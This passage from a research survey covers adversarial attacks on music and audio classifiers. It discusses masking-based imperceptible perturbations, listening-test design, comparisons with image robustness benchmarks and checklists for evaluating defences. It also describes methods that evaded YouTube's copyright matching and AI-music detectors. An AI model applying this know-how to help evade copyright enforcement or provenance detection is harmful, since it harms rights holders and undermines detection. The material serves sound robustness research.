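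Pitch shifting was harder for the detector to handle, because it combines a change of speed with time stretching, which weakens the peaks. On Suno v5, the detector found only about 16 per cent of the pitch-shifted AI tracks, as calculated from its precision of 0.987 and its F1 score of 0.279 (F1 combines precision with the share of AI tracks found). It still scored a random AI track higher than a random human one 96 per cent of the time. Dugelay and colleagues suggest that a new decision threshold or more training could recover much of the loss.

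They did not test equalisation, dynamic range compression or lossy file formats, and they report no gradient attack. The detector also needs retraining for each new generator. Its design guarantees that a change of speed only shifts the pattern of peaks, but offers no guarantee against a perturbation computed to weaken the peaks.

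## Measuring whether listeners hear the change

An adversarial perturbation is supposed to change a model's output without changing what people hear. Most papers on music report a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) and a few listening examples as evidence that people can't hear the change. But SNR only compares the music's energy with the perturbation's, while audibility also depends on the perturbation's frequencies, its timing and the music around it.

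### How loud sounds hide quiet ones

Even in silence, people hear a tone only above a certain level, and very low and very high tones must be louder than those in between. Another sound can raise this threshold, an effect called masking. *Dompteur* (Eisenhofer, Schönherr et al., 2021) describes two forms. In frequency masking, a loud sound hides quieter ones at nearby frequencies while it plays. A strong tone at 1,000 Hz can hide a weak one at 1,100 Hz, but it hardly affects a hiss at 8,000 Hz. In temporal masking, a loud sound hides quieter ones that come shortly before or after it. The effect is much stronger afterwards, because the ear needs up to a few hundred milliseconds to recover.

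A full chorus may mask a perturbation that becomes obvious as a piano note fades. A clipping bound does not prevent this, because it sets the same maximum change for every sample, however loud the music is.

Suppose a perturbation changes every sample by ε = 0.001. In a passage with an RMS level of 0.1, the SNR is 40 dB. In a passage at 0.005, the same perturbation has a fifth of the music's amplitude, and the SNR is 14 dB. If a ten-second recording spends nine seconds at 0.1 and one at 0.005, its overall SNR is 39.5 dB. The quiet second hardly affects the result because the overall SNR is the ratio of the music's total energy to the perturbation's total energy.

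This would explain why listeners could hear some of the Soundpark perturbations in quiet passages, despite an average SNR of about 39 dB.

The segmental SNR, a common refinement, computes the ratio in decibels for each short segment and averages the results. For the ten-second recording it is 37.4 dB, still far from 14 dB. The average also depends on the type of recording. Eisenhofer and colleagues altered recordings of music and birdsong so that a speech recogniser would transcribe them as a chosen sentence. The segmental SNR averaged 23.3 dB for music and 11.8 dB for birdsong, yet the altered recordings sounded similarly distorted. The researchers attribute the difference to the wider range of levels in music. Reporting the lowest segments as well as the average would tell readers more about the quiet passages.

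### Comparing spectra and collections

A common definition of the log-spectral distance, which compares two spectrograms in decibels, is

LSD = (1/M) · Σₘ √( (1/K) · Σₖ ( 20 · log₁₀|X(m, k)| − 20 · log₁₀|X̂(m, k)| )² )

for M windows and K frequencies. It takes quiet passages into account, but tends to give them too much weight. If noise raises an entry from 90 to 70 dB below the loudest one, the difference is 20 dB, even if nobody could hear either level. Doubling the amplitude of a prominent note adds a difference of only 6 dB. The formula includes neither masking nor hearing thresholds.

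The Fréchet audio distance instead uses a pretrained network's embeddings of short pieces of audio. It fits a Gaussian to the embeddings of one collection of recordings and another to those of a second collection, and calculates

FAD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ )

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of each collection. Researchers usually use it to check whether generated music resembles real music overall. It is awkward for judging one altered recording, because it never matches an individual recording with its original. A single short clip also provides too few embeddings for a reliable fit. With the 768-number embeddings of MERT, a pretrained music model, each covariance matrix has 295,296 separate entries to estimate.

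### Keeping the perturbation below the hearing threshold

Psychoacoustic models estimate the hearing threshold directly. MP3 encoders have long used them to decide which parts of a recording to discard. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, were the first to build such a model into an attack on a speech recogniser. They calculated a threshold H for every time t and frequency k of the original recording, and aimed to keep the level D of the perturbation within a tolerance λ of it:

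D(t, k) ≤ H(t, k) + λ

The attack scaled the gradient down as the perturbation approached this limit and set it to zero where the perturbation exceeded it.

SNR did not reliably rank the results. It averaged 15.9 dB without the thresholds, 21.8 dB with a tolerance of 20 dB and 19.4 dB with no tolerance, even though the average excess over the hearing threshold was lowest with no tolerance. Music hid the changes better than speech did. Without the thresholds, the average excess after 500 iterations was 4.9 dB for music and 10.1 dB for speech.

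Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, turned the threshold into a penalty that gradient descent can minimise:

ℓ = average over k of max( p(k) − θ(k), 0 )

Here p is the perturbation's level and θ the masking threshold at frequency k, both in decibels. Anything below the threshold adds no penalty, so the perturbation can be strong wherever the recording masks it. To find θ, the researchers located the prominent peaks in each window, estimated how much each one masks nearby frequencies, and combined these estimates with the threshold of hearing in silence.

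Minimising the penalty from the start proved difficult, so the attack first used an ordinary clipping bound to find a small perturbation that worked. It then removed the bound and moved the perturbation below the threshold, increasing the penalty's weight as long as the perturbation still worked.

The researchers recruited 80 people online and gave each of them one of three listening tasks. They compared their attack with Carlini and Wagner's speech attack, which does not account for masking.

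| Listeners' answer | Unaltered recording | Attack without masking | Attack with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard noise in a single recording | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Picked the original from a pair | 50% expected by chance | 82% | 66% |
| Judged two recordings identical | 85% | 24% | 76% |

Masking made the perturbation much harder to hear, but whether it counts as inaudible depends on the listening task. People who heard one recording at a time did not rate the masked version as significantly noisier than a clean one. When they heard both versions, they picked the original about two thirds of the time.

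Listeners' answers also depended on the other sounds in the test. In a second round, with much noisier altered recordings, the share of listeners who heard noise in the clean recordings fell from 19 to 6 per cent. Qin and colleagues suggest that the obvious noise gave people something to compare the clean recordings with.

Later attacks still use these thresholds, but using them does not guarantee that a perturbation is inaudible. Makarov and colleagues allowed tolerances of up to 40 dB, which lets a perturbation reach 100 times the threshold amplitude. The models also depend on an assumed playback volume. Qin and colleagues set the loudest peak in each window's spectrum to 96 dB, but a listener who turns up the volume may hear noise that is below the model's threshold in silence.

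### Predicting listeners' ratings

In *Perception-Aware Attack*, Duan, Qu and colleagues (2022) trained a model on people's judgements of altered music rather than starting from a theory of hearing. They played 60 pairs of five-second clips to 35 students, who rated the change in each pair from 0 (imperceptible) to 5 (very noisy). The researchers aligned the two clips in each pair in time and computed their differences in pitch, rhythm, timbre and loudness. They then trained a random forest to predict the average rating from these four numbers.

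They compared measures by rank correlation, which is 1 when a measure puts the clips in the same order as listeners do and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.01 for signal-to-noise ratio, 0.09 for the largest change to any sample, 0.39 for the square root of the perturbation's energy, and 0.96 for the random forest.

These figures do not show that SNR is useless for typical attacks, because the clips contained either added notes or noise at SNRs of 0 to 15 dB, far louder than the perturbations in the instrument and recommender attacks, which had SNRs of around 40 dB. The 0.96 is probably too high, because Duan and colleagues call the corresponding prediction error a training error. On new clips, the mean squared error rose from 0.15 to 0.41 for 14 of the original listeners and to 0.58 for 15 new ones, a typical miss of about three quarters of a point for the new group.

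The model's accuracy also depends heavily on which kinds of alteration it was trained on. When the researchers trained it only on added notes, its error on the new clips rose from 0.41 to 2.01 for the first group. A gradient-based perturbation could be just as different from its training data.

Despite these limits, the model guided an effective attack on YouTube's copyright matching. The attack added quiet instruments playing the same notes as the original, then searched the mixtures that evaded a substitute detector for the one with the lowest predicted rating. The search did not use gradients because the pitch and rhythm calculations are not differentiable.

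For a listening test, the researchers made each type of perturbation just strong enough to evade YouTube. For classical music, the two groups of listeners gave the added instruments average ratings of 0.7 and 1.6. Both groups gave an attack with masking thresholds 2.6, and they gave random noise 3.4 and 3.1. Masking made the noise less noticeable but could not hide the amount needed to evade YouTube.

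Listeners may also hear an extra instrument without thinking anything is wrong. Two groups of people who did not know the music heard altered clips without the originals. In the first group, 81 per cent of answers did not clearly report anything abnormal, and in the second, 70 per cent did not. Duan and colleagues report no answers for unaltered clips, so it is unclear how many of the clear reports were false alarms.

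*E2E-VGuard* (2025), which perturbs speech recordings to hinder voice cloning, combines a masking penalty with a limit on energy. It uses energy because that did best among the simple measures in Duan and colleagues' study, although a correlation of 0.39 is weak support for the choice.

### A study with 18,000 pairs

The group behind MAIA later ran a much larger study. Liu and colleagues recruited 200 volunteers, 50 of them with a musical background, who listened on their own headphones. They heard ten-second clips altered in six ways:

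- random noise with limited energy
- random noise with a limited peak
- noise in one frequency band
- a pitch shift of up to five semitones
- a speed change of up to 20 per cent
- dynamic range compression, which reduces the difference between loud and quiet passages

At least five people rated each of the 18,000 pairs from 1 (identical) to 5 (dissimilar). In a separate forced-choice task, listeners heard an original and two altered versions and chose the version closer to the original. Each altered version's score was the number of times listeners chose it. Forced choice avoids the problem that people may use the rating scale differently.

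With the raw ratings, the rank correlation was 0.18 for SNR. The highest was 0.35, for the Fréchet audio distance with MERT embeddings. The forced choices gave somewhat higher correlations.

| Measure | Rank correlation with forced choices |
|---|---|
| SNR | 0.26 |
| PEMO-Q, a model of human hearing | 0.31 |
| Log-spectral distance | 0.32 |
| Fréchet audio distance, MERT embeddings | 0.44 |
| Learned measure, simpler version | 0.55 |
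| Learned measure, full version | 0.65 |

The learned measure adds a small transformer to MERT, whose weights stay fixed. Training pulls the embeddings of an original and its altered version together and pushes other clips away. This objective does not include the listeners' judgements, but the researchers used them to decide when to stop training. The distance between two recordings is the distance between their average embeddings.

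The choice of alterations puts SNR at a disadvantage. After a pitch shift or speed change, the altered samples no longer line up with the original ones. As with MAIA's regenerated passages, the difference can then have about twice the energy of the original. This gives an SNR of −3 dB whether the shift is one semitone or five, so SNR cannot rank these changes by size. SNR might still rank noise of the same type fairly well, but the study does not report correlations within each type of alteration.

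A shift of five semitones is also easy to hear, since it raises or lowers a melody by the interval between C and F. None of the six alterations came from an attack that used a model's gradients. The results are therefore more about how people compare different kinds of musical change than about how well they hear adversarial noise.

The learned measure's transformer receives a description of the alteration, including its size, along with the audio. Liu and colleagues do not say whether it also received this description when they compared its distances with the listeners' choices. If it did, it might have done well partly because the description identified the clips with large pitch shifts. An unknown attack comes with no such description. Training also pulls a clip shifted by five semitones towards its original, just as it does a clip with faint noise, although listeners would judge the two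 changes very differently.

The number of reference recordings is unclear too. Liu and colleagues describe 1,000 unique tracks in one place and 3,000 reference tracks in another. Three clips from each of 1,000 tracks would explain both numbers. In that case, clips from the same track may have ended up in both the training and test data, which would make the test easier.

### Training a model within a perceptual limit

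Liu and colleagues also used their learned distance measure for adversarial training. They allowed any altered recording whose distance from the original stayed below a limit, instead of limiting the change to each sample.

They tested the trained models against a set of attacks and recorded the worst result for each model.

| Training | Cover songs (mAP), clean | Cover songs (mAP), attacked | Genre (accuracy), clean | Genre (accuracy), attacked |
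|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.845 | 0.021 | 0.828 | 0.035 |
| Adversarial, limit on the waveform | 0.820 | 0.315 | 0.805 | 0.330 |
| Adversarial, simpler learned measure | 0.831 | 0.415 | 0.812 | 0.402 |
| Adversarial, full learned measure | 0.835 | 0.535 | 0.818 | 0.465 |

The full measure gave the best scores under attack and lowered scores on clean recordings by only 0.01 in both tasks. However, Liu and colleagues do not name the attacks or state their strength. If the attacks resembled the six alterations, the models trained with the learned measure had an advantage, because training had already made their embeddings less sensitive to such changes. The clean scores for ordinary training, 0.845 and 0.828, are also the same doubtful figures as in the MAIA experiments.

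According to the published training objective, the model takes in only the average embedding, and the limit applies to that average. Training therefore covers only small movements of the embedding, but an inaudible change to the waveform might move it much further. An attack that computes gradients through MERT back to the audio samples, with a limit based on auditory masking, could show whether such changes exist.

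### Designing a listening test

A listening test should use the perturbations that the attack produced, on a random sample of recordings that includes quiet passages. Testing several perturbation levels would show at what level listeners begin to notice the change. Testing random noise at the same levels would show whether the attack's perturbations are harder to hear than noise.

Listening tests need unaltered recordings as a control, because people sometimes hear differences that do not exist. In Qin and colleagues' test, 15 per cent of answers about identical pairs were wrong. MAIA's average ratings of 3.8 and 4.0 out of 5 are hard to interpret because Liu and colleagues report no ratings for identical pairs.

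Schönherr and colleagues used a standard format for rating sound quality. Thirty listeners in a soundproofed room scored several versions of each clip from 0 to 100. They were not told that one version was the original and another was a deliberately poor example. The researchers excluded three people who repeatedly failed to recognise one or the other. The rest usually scored the original higher than the masked versions, so the masking did not make the changes inaudible.

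The order of the questions also matters, because people learn what to listen for. Qin and colleagues' listeners became about 3 per cent better at spotting altered recordings in the second half of the test. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) left questions that revealed how the attack sounded until near the end of the test and shuffled the items within each question type, but the online player showed a small picture of each waveform, which might have revealed some answers.

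Playback equipment can matter too. Liao and colleagues had 20 volunteers with a musical background judge 150 altered singing clips through loudspeakers and another 150 through good headphones. In Eisenhofer and colleagues' online test with 355 people, the type of device explained almost none of the variation in quality scores for speech, but many of those perturbations were loud. Tests of faint perturbations should at least fix the volume and record which device each listener used.

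Finally, the test needs enough answers from each person. Suppose one listener in ten always hears the change and the others guess between two options. Together they will be right 55 per cent of the time, and a test would need about 780 independent answers for an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing this from guessing. The source separation test, with 99 answers per type, was far too small for that. Checking each listener's results separately would reveal the difference with far fewer answers. If everyone answers 20 times, the listeners who hear the change will get all 20 right, while a guesser has about a one in a million chance of doing so.

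## How attacks on music differ from attacks on images

Most attacks on music models use algorithms first developed for images. Prinz and Flexer took two of their four attacks on the instrument classifier directly from image work and adapted the other two from speech recognition. *Adversarially Training for Audio Classifiers* (2020) explains that image attacks carry over easily because the most accurate audio classifiers of the time took two-dimensional representations of sound as input, much like pictures.

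The inputs are also similar in size. Ten seconds of audio at 16,000 samples per second contain 160,000 values, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, contains 150,528. Many small aligned changes can therefore add up in both audio and images.

However, counting samples probably overstates what an attacker can do to a music model. The instrument classifier's front end turns ten seconds of audio into about 31,300 numbers, a fifth as many as it receives, and discards most of the information about phase. Some changes to the waveform therefore barely change what the network receives, whereas an image classifier usually takes in every pixel value. This follows from the front end's arithmetic, and no experiment described here measures how much it limits attacks.

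### Why 24 and 40 decibels do not rank the two fields

Image researchers often limit the change to each pixel to 8/255, which is eight steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. If an image has a level of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and every pixel changes by the full amount, the SNR is

20 · log₁₀( 0.5 / (8/255) ) ≈ 24 dB

The perturbations in the instrument and recommender studies averaged around 40 dB, about a sixth of the relative amplitude of those in image attacks. This does not mean that music models are six times as fragile as image models.

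The image figure is a limit that evaluators set in advance, mainly to test models trained to resist attacks. The music figure is the average size of perturbations that succeeded against undefended models. Undefended image classifiers also typically fail at perturbations well below 8/255.

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) also has a different meaning for images, because pixel values include a constant brightness. If an image's pixels have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, a perturbation of 8/255 has an SNR of 25 dB relative to the full pixel values, but only 18 dB relative to the variation around the mean, which carries the visible detail. Audio doesn't have this ambiguity because a waveform varies around zero.

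The number of classes also affects how easy an attack is. Saadatpanah and colleagues point out that ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, has many classes for similar cats and dogs, which makes it easy to push an image into a neighbouring class. A classifier with 12 instruments gives an attacker far fewer classes to aim for.

The choice of model can matter more than the difference between music and images. In the genre experiments by Kereliuk and colleagues, successful perturbations averaged 37.8 dB for one network and 9.6 dB for another on the same recordings. This 28 dB difference is larger than the 16 dB difference between the image limit and the music results.

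A fair comparison would use undefended models in both fields and find the smallest successful perturbation for each input. It would then compare those sizes with the smallest changes people notice, measured in listening tests for music and viewing tests for images.

### The logarithm amplifies gradients in quiet bands

An image classifier usually rescales its pixels with one mean and one standard deviation per colour channel, so a small change to a pixel has the same effect on the network's input in dark and bright areas. Most music models take the logarithm of the energy in each frequency band, so the effect of a small change depends on how loud the band is.

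Let E = Σₖ wₖ|Xₖ|² be the energy in a mel band, where |Xₖ| is the magnitude at frequency k and wₖ its weight in the band. The front end outputs S = 10 · log₁₀ E. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to one magnitude is

∂L/∂|Xₖ| = ( ∂L/∂S ) · 8.69 · wₖ|Xₖ| / E

If every magnitude in the band becomes ten times smaller, the numerator falls by a factor of 10 and E by a factor of 100. The slope is then ten times as steep, provided the network's sensitivity, ∂L/∂S, stays the same.

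For example, adding 0.001 to a magnitude of 1 raises its level by 0.009 dB, but adding it to a magnitude of 0.01 raises the level by 0.83 dB, about 95 times as much. Adding a small constant to E before taking the logarithm would limit this effect in near silence.

The gradient at each audio sample combines contributions from all the bands, so quiet bands can dominate it. Recorded music usually has less energy at high frequencies, which would explain why Prinz and Flexer's perturbations, when audible, sounded like faint high-frequency noise. Quiet bands also mask perturbations less, so a perturbation may be most effective where listeners can hear it.

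The logarithm cannot fully explain this, because the 2015 genre networks had no logarithm and their adversarial examples also differed from the originals most clearly at high frequencies. Those networks divided each frequency's magnitude by its standard deviation in the training data. If the treble varies a hundred times less than the bass, this step makes the treble's gradient a hundred times larger relative to the bass's. The scaling stays the same throughout a recording, whereas the logarithm increases the gradient only where the sound is quiet.

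More detailed evidence comes from speech. *Leveraging Domain Features for Detecting Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Speech Recognition* (2022) compares the average spectra of clean and attacked versions of a sentence. Speech has little energy at high frequencies, so the changes stood out more there. *On the Detection of Adaptive Adversarial Attacks in Speaker Verification Systems* (2022) shows an attacked recording with more energy both in the quiet background and at high frequencies. The paper's detector therefore focuses on high frequencies.

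Another speech study, *Mel Frequency Spectral Domain Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems* (2022), found the opposite pattern, with perturbations from projected gradient descent concentrated in the lower mel bands. The formula allows for this, because ∂L/∂S may be much larger in the bands that the network relies on most. A direct test for music would be to train the same network with and without the logarithm and compare the spectra of the perturbations.

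*Trainable Frontend For Robust and Far-Field Keyword Spotting* (Wang, Getreuer and colleagues, 2016) replaces the logarithm with automatic gain control, which evens out differences in loudness. This might not remove the effect, because gain control also boosts quiet sounds and so could amplify their gradients in a similar way.

Taking raw audio as input does not make a model robust. *Defensive Tensorization* (2021) reports that a waveform model for recognising a small set of words did about six percentage points worse under attack than a model with a logarithmic mel front end. But the test used only the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single large step. Such a step works poorly through a logarithm, whose gradient changes quickly in quiet bands, so the comparison may make the mel model look more robust than it is.

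### A single sample affects several windows

An image classifier receives each pixel value as a separate number, and some attacks change only one pixel. In music, a single audio sample affects many values in a spectrogram. In the instrument classifier's front end, each sample lies in four overlapping windows and contributes to all the frequencies in each of them.

Changing one sample in a 2,048-sample window by 0.001 changes the magnitude at each frequency by at most 0.001. This is negligible in noise-like music with an RMS level of 0.1, where a typical magnitude is about 2.8. A tone with a peak of 0.001 that lasts for the whole window also changes each sample by no more than 0.001, but it changes the magnitude at its own frequency by up to about 0.5, which is about 500 times as much.

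An attack on the waveform can change every sample freely, and it uses the gradient to find coordinated patterns of changes. Attacks that change the spectrogram are more constrained because neighbouring entries cannot vary independently, so Kereliuk and colleagues needed an extra projection to obtain valid audio.

Some studies of sound events attack the spectrogram directly. *Robustness of Neural Architectures for Audio Event Detection* (2022) perturbed each value of the logarithmic mel spectrogram by at most 0.1. Transformer models were the most robust, while the accuracy of a residual network, a type of convolutional network, collapsed. This ranking may not hold for attacks that change the recording itself.

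A limit on changes to logarithmic values also differs from a limit on changes to samples. Before any normalisation, a fixed change in the logarithm is a fixed percentage change in energy, so it allows larger absolute changes where the music is loud.

It is uncertain how much the overlap restricts an attacker. In the source separation experiments on Open-Unmix, attacks computed on the spectrogram and on the waveform did almost equal damage after conversion to audio.

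### Recordings vary in length

Image classifiers usually resize or crop every photograph to the same dimensions, but Prinz and Flexer's clips lasted from 0.3 to 29.29 seconds. An attacker could therefore change 4,800 samples in the shortest clip and almost 470,000 in the longest. If a clip was too short for the network, they repeated its spectrogram before and after the original, which also repeated any perturbation in the clip.

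Recordings vary in length, so models have to combine evidence from across each recording, and the method they use affects how much an attacker must change. The convolutional genre network averages its probabilities over 2.35-second pieces. Suppose it gives the correct genre a probability of 0.7 and one rival 0.3 in each of 12 pieces. An attacker who could push these probabilities to 0 and 1 in individual pieces would have to do so in four of them to give the rival the higher average.

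In the instrument classifier, which takes the maximum over time, changing a single moment can be enough.

Concentrating a perturbation in one moment also affects the reported SNR. If an equally loud recording is divided into 12 equal pieces and only one is perturbed, at an SNR of 30 dB within that piece, the SNR of the whole recording is almost 41 dB. Two attacks with the same overall SNR can therefore have very different peak perturbation levels.

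Many image classifiers also use pooling, averaging over positions in the picture. But their inputs have a fixed size, so the number of positions is the same for every image.

### Small changes of tuning and tempo

Music also allows edits that leave the content intact but change almost every audio sample. Qin and Lerch shifted the pitch of test recordings by up to five semitones, in steps of about a fifth of a semitone. They measured a genre classifier's accuracy on GTZAN and on a second collection of 8,000 clips.

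Accuracy was highest without a pitch shift, at 88.0 and 61.9 per cent. It generally fell as the shift grew, but it peaked locally near whole semitones and dropped between them, fluctuating by up to about 10 per cent. A half-semitone shift could therefore reduce accuracy more than a full-semitone shift, although it changes the music less.

This is probably because most electronic instruments use the same standard tuning, so their notes fall at nearly the same frequencies in every recording. The pattern was strong for pop but hardly visible for jazz, which fits this explanation. Real performances can deviate from standard tuning by half a semitone or more, for instance because of historic instruments or room temperature, so the classifier was sensitive to a difference that occurs naturally.

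Training on recordings pitch-shifted in fine steps removed the pattern. Qin and Lerch warn that the more common practice of shifting training data by whole semitones could leave it in place, because the notes stay close to the standard frequencies.

These experiments applied the same shift to every recording and used no gradients. An attacker who chose the most harmful shift for each recording would do at least as much damage. As with regenerated passages, a clipping bound is little use here, so the shift has to be limited in semitones or percentages of tempo.

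Whether an edit is harmless depends on the task. Raising the pitch changes the correct answer for a model that identifies keys. Qin and Lerch kept the tempo constant because earlier work had shown that tempo is relevant to genre, whereas Sturm treated tempo changes of a few per cent as irrelevant to the style of ballroom music. Image edits such as small rotations and changes of brightness raise the same question of when the correct answer changes.

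### Files that bypass the microphone

A perturbation on a real stop sign has to work through different cameras, from different angles and in different light. Saadatpanah and colleagues contrast this with copyright matching, where the attacker uploads a finished file.

This difference lies in how people use the models, not in images and music themselves. People also upload photographs directly, and the standard image tests described below give altered files straight to the classifier. Music can also reach a model through a microphone, as when a phone app recognises a song playing in a café.

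Uploaded files may still go through compression or resampling. The attacks on AudioTag and YouTube's Content ID worked despite any conversion those services applied, but only for two songs. A study that relies on an unaltered upload should therefore at least test common file formats.

### Image researchers share attacks and leaderboards

Evaluators of image classifiers can use AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020. As *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) explains, its standard version combines four attacks:

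- projected gradient descent that maximises the cross-entropy
- a targeted version with a loss based on differences between logits
- a targeted search for the smallest successful perturbation
- a random search that needs no gradients

An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail. A separate version handles defences that involve randomness by averaging gradients over repeated runs.

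The two gradient attacks in AutoAttack adjust their step size as they run. They start with a step of twice the clipping bound, the same ratio that Hoedt and colleagues used for their emotion models. The emotion attack kept that step for up to 1,000 iterations. AutoAttack halves it at set checkpoints if fewer than 75 per cent of recent iterations increased the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, and then continues from the best perturbation found so far.

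The gradient-free search helps expose gradient masking. In November 2026, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* reported a robust accuracy of 50.45 per cent for a small network trained with a fast method. The other attacks in the suite found no errors that the two gradient attacks had missed, which is consistent with there being no masking.

*RobustBench*, a public leaderboard launched in 2020, uses AutoAttack to score models. It excludes some designs, such as classifiers with zero gradients, because they can defeat standard attacks without being robust. Its creators also invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack seems to overestimate robustness.

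*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's 186 models with ordinary classifiers. The table shows the most robust model for three of the four tests, with accuracies in per cent. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes.

| Collection | Limit per pixel | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary classifier, without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
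| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.60 | 75.28 | 99.50 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.13 | 44.78 | 96.08 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80 | 62.12 | 91.00 |

The newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024, so these figures had been the highest for some time. The two CIFAR datasets have the same perturbation limit and image size, but robust accuracy is 30 points lower with 100 classes than with ten. Robust accuracy on ten genres would therefore be hard to compare with robust accuracy on ImageNet.

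Making a model robust also still lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. On ImageNet, the most robust model is 12 percentage points less accurate on these images than the best ordinary classifier, although part of that gap comes from differences in architecture.

Ranking models at a single perturbation limit can be misleading. When Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) changed the limit in *Adversarial Frontiers*, all ten of their ImageNet models moved by at least two places in the ranking. They recommend plotting robust accuracy over the whole range of perturbation sizes. They also note that AutoAttack does not show how close its result is to the true worst case. On 13 defended models, their own combinations of attacks matched or outperformed it in most cases.

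### Music studies set their own limits

The music experiments described so far do not use a common set of attacks or a common limit on perturbation size. Kereliuk and colleagues set a minimum SNR of 15 dB for some tests and practically none for others. Prinz and Flexer chose their settings based on how many attacks succeeded, and the recommender experiments used clipping bounds from 0.1 to 1.0. Liu and colleagues do not name the attacks they used to test their adversarially trained genre models, so those accuracies cannot be compared with the image results.

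Among these studies, MUSEBENCH comes closest to a shared benchmark. It tested 11 detectors of AI-generated music, but its perturbations used the gradients of only two.

AutoAttack would need changes before it could fill this gap. It is designed for classifiers with a fixed set of classes, which suits genre and instrument models but not recommenders, emotion ratings or source separation. Its random search changes square patches of an image, so a waveform version would need a different kind of change, such as short bursts of sound. Music researchers would also have to agree on a limit for the perturbation's size that accounts for the signal level of each recording.

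Shared models and code make it easier to build on earlier work. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reused 17 ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench to study how such models categorise images. For music, Prinz and Flexer published the code for their experiments, so other researchers can try stronger attacks on the same kind of instrument classifier.

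## What a robustness evaluation of a music model requires

Image researchers learned how to test robustness from defences that failed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had just accepted. Seven relied on making gradients useless to an attacker, and the paper's attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) then tested thirteen newer defences. The creators of almost all of them had already tried attacks designed for the defence, but the paper's attacks still substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, using only known techniques.

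An attack may fail because the model is robust or because the search for adversarial examples was poor, so most of a robustness evaluation consists of checking the attack. Many of the checks below come from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, which also warns that a useless defence could pass every item on its checklist.

### Who attacks, and within what limit

An evaluation needs a threat model, meaning a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Without one, nobody can show that a claim of robustness is false.

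Different attackers accept different changes to the music. An artist who wants a song to appear in more recommendation lists needs it to sound almost perfect. Someone who uploads a copyrighted song may accept audible noise. A researcher may have no attacker in mind and only want to find the worst case. Random testing is a poor way to do that because, if a system fails on one in a billion inputs, a million random tests have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a failure.

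Evaluators should assume that the attacker knows how the system and its defence work. A defence may use a secret that its owner can easily replace and that an attacker cannot work out by querying the system. The secret could be a small random pitch shift drawn afresh for every upload, but not a single fixed shift, because an attacker could find that by trying different uploads.

The limit on how much an attack may alter the audio has to suit the kind of change. For added noise, it could be a clipping bound stated together with the recording's level. For pitch shifts it should be in semitones, and for regenerated passages in seconds of replaced music. The threat model is too vague if two readers could disagree about whether a particular file breaks the robustness claim.

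### Gradients through every processing step

A music system may resample a file, mix it to mono and cut out a section before it computes a spectrogram. An end-to-end attack has to differentiate through all of these steps. To check the gradient, an evaluator can pick a random direction v and a small number h, and compare two ways of computing the slope:

( L(x + hv) − L(x − hv) ) / 2h ≈ ∇L · v

If the two sides clearly differ for several directions, some step is blocking or distorting the gradient. Gradients of exactly zero over long passages are another sign of this, unless the system ignores those passages, as the Soundpark recommender ignores everything outside the middle two minutes. The evaluator should also run the finished file through the original system, because a perturbation may work only on the differentiable copy built for the attack.

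The filter attack by Dettmer and colleagues illustrates how a gradient can go wrong. Their filter multiplies every value xᵢⱼ in mel band i by the same factor hᵢ, which gives x′ᵢⱼ = hᵢxᵢⱼ. By the chain rule, the slope for that factor is

∂L/∂hᵢ = Σⱼ xᵢⱼ · ∂L/∂x′ᵢⱼ

The published update leaves out xᵢⱼ and sums only the gradients with respect to the spectrogram values. If the code does the same, quiet moments count as much as loud ones, and the filter can move in the wrong direction where the spectrogram has negative values.

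Some steps, such as rounding or picking the highest peaks, have no useful slope. Athalye and colleagues handle them with backward pass differentiable approximation. The attack runs the exact step on the forward pass and substitutes a similar, differentiable function only when it computes the gradient. For example, rounding to 16 bits barely changes a sample, so the attack can treat the slope of the rounding step as 1. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more iterations.

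Using the approximation in both the forward and backward passes worked much less well in their experiments, or not at all. The mutual proximity attacks in *Defending a Music Recommender Against Hubness-Based Adversarial Attacks* used it in both passes, and used the exact count only to determine when to stop. Using exact comparisons in the forward pass would be an easy improvement to test.

### Strong attacks with enough iterations

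An attack's settings can determine whether a model appears robust. Tramèr and colleagues tested a defence that combined several image classifiers trained to give diverse predictions. Its creators had reported 48 per cent accuracy under an attack with only ten iterations. The table shows the accuracy that remained after each successive change Tramèr and colleagues made to improve the attack.

| Attack | Accuracy |
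|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 iterations | 20% |
| 250 iterations | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack added | 5% |
| The different attack repeated | 0% |

The attack that differs from projected gradient descent starts from a heavily altered image that the model already misclassifies, then moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the original. Close variants of projected gradient descent would have helped much less, because they tend to fail on the same inputs as it does.

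The step size and the number of iterations have to suit the clipping bound. In the most permissive attack on the defended recommender, the bound was 1.0, but 500 steps of 0.0005 could change a sample by at most 0.25, a quarter of the allowed range. Steps can also be too large, like those in the emotion study, which were twice the clipping bound. A sensible search starts with large steps and reduces them.

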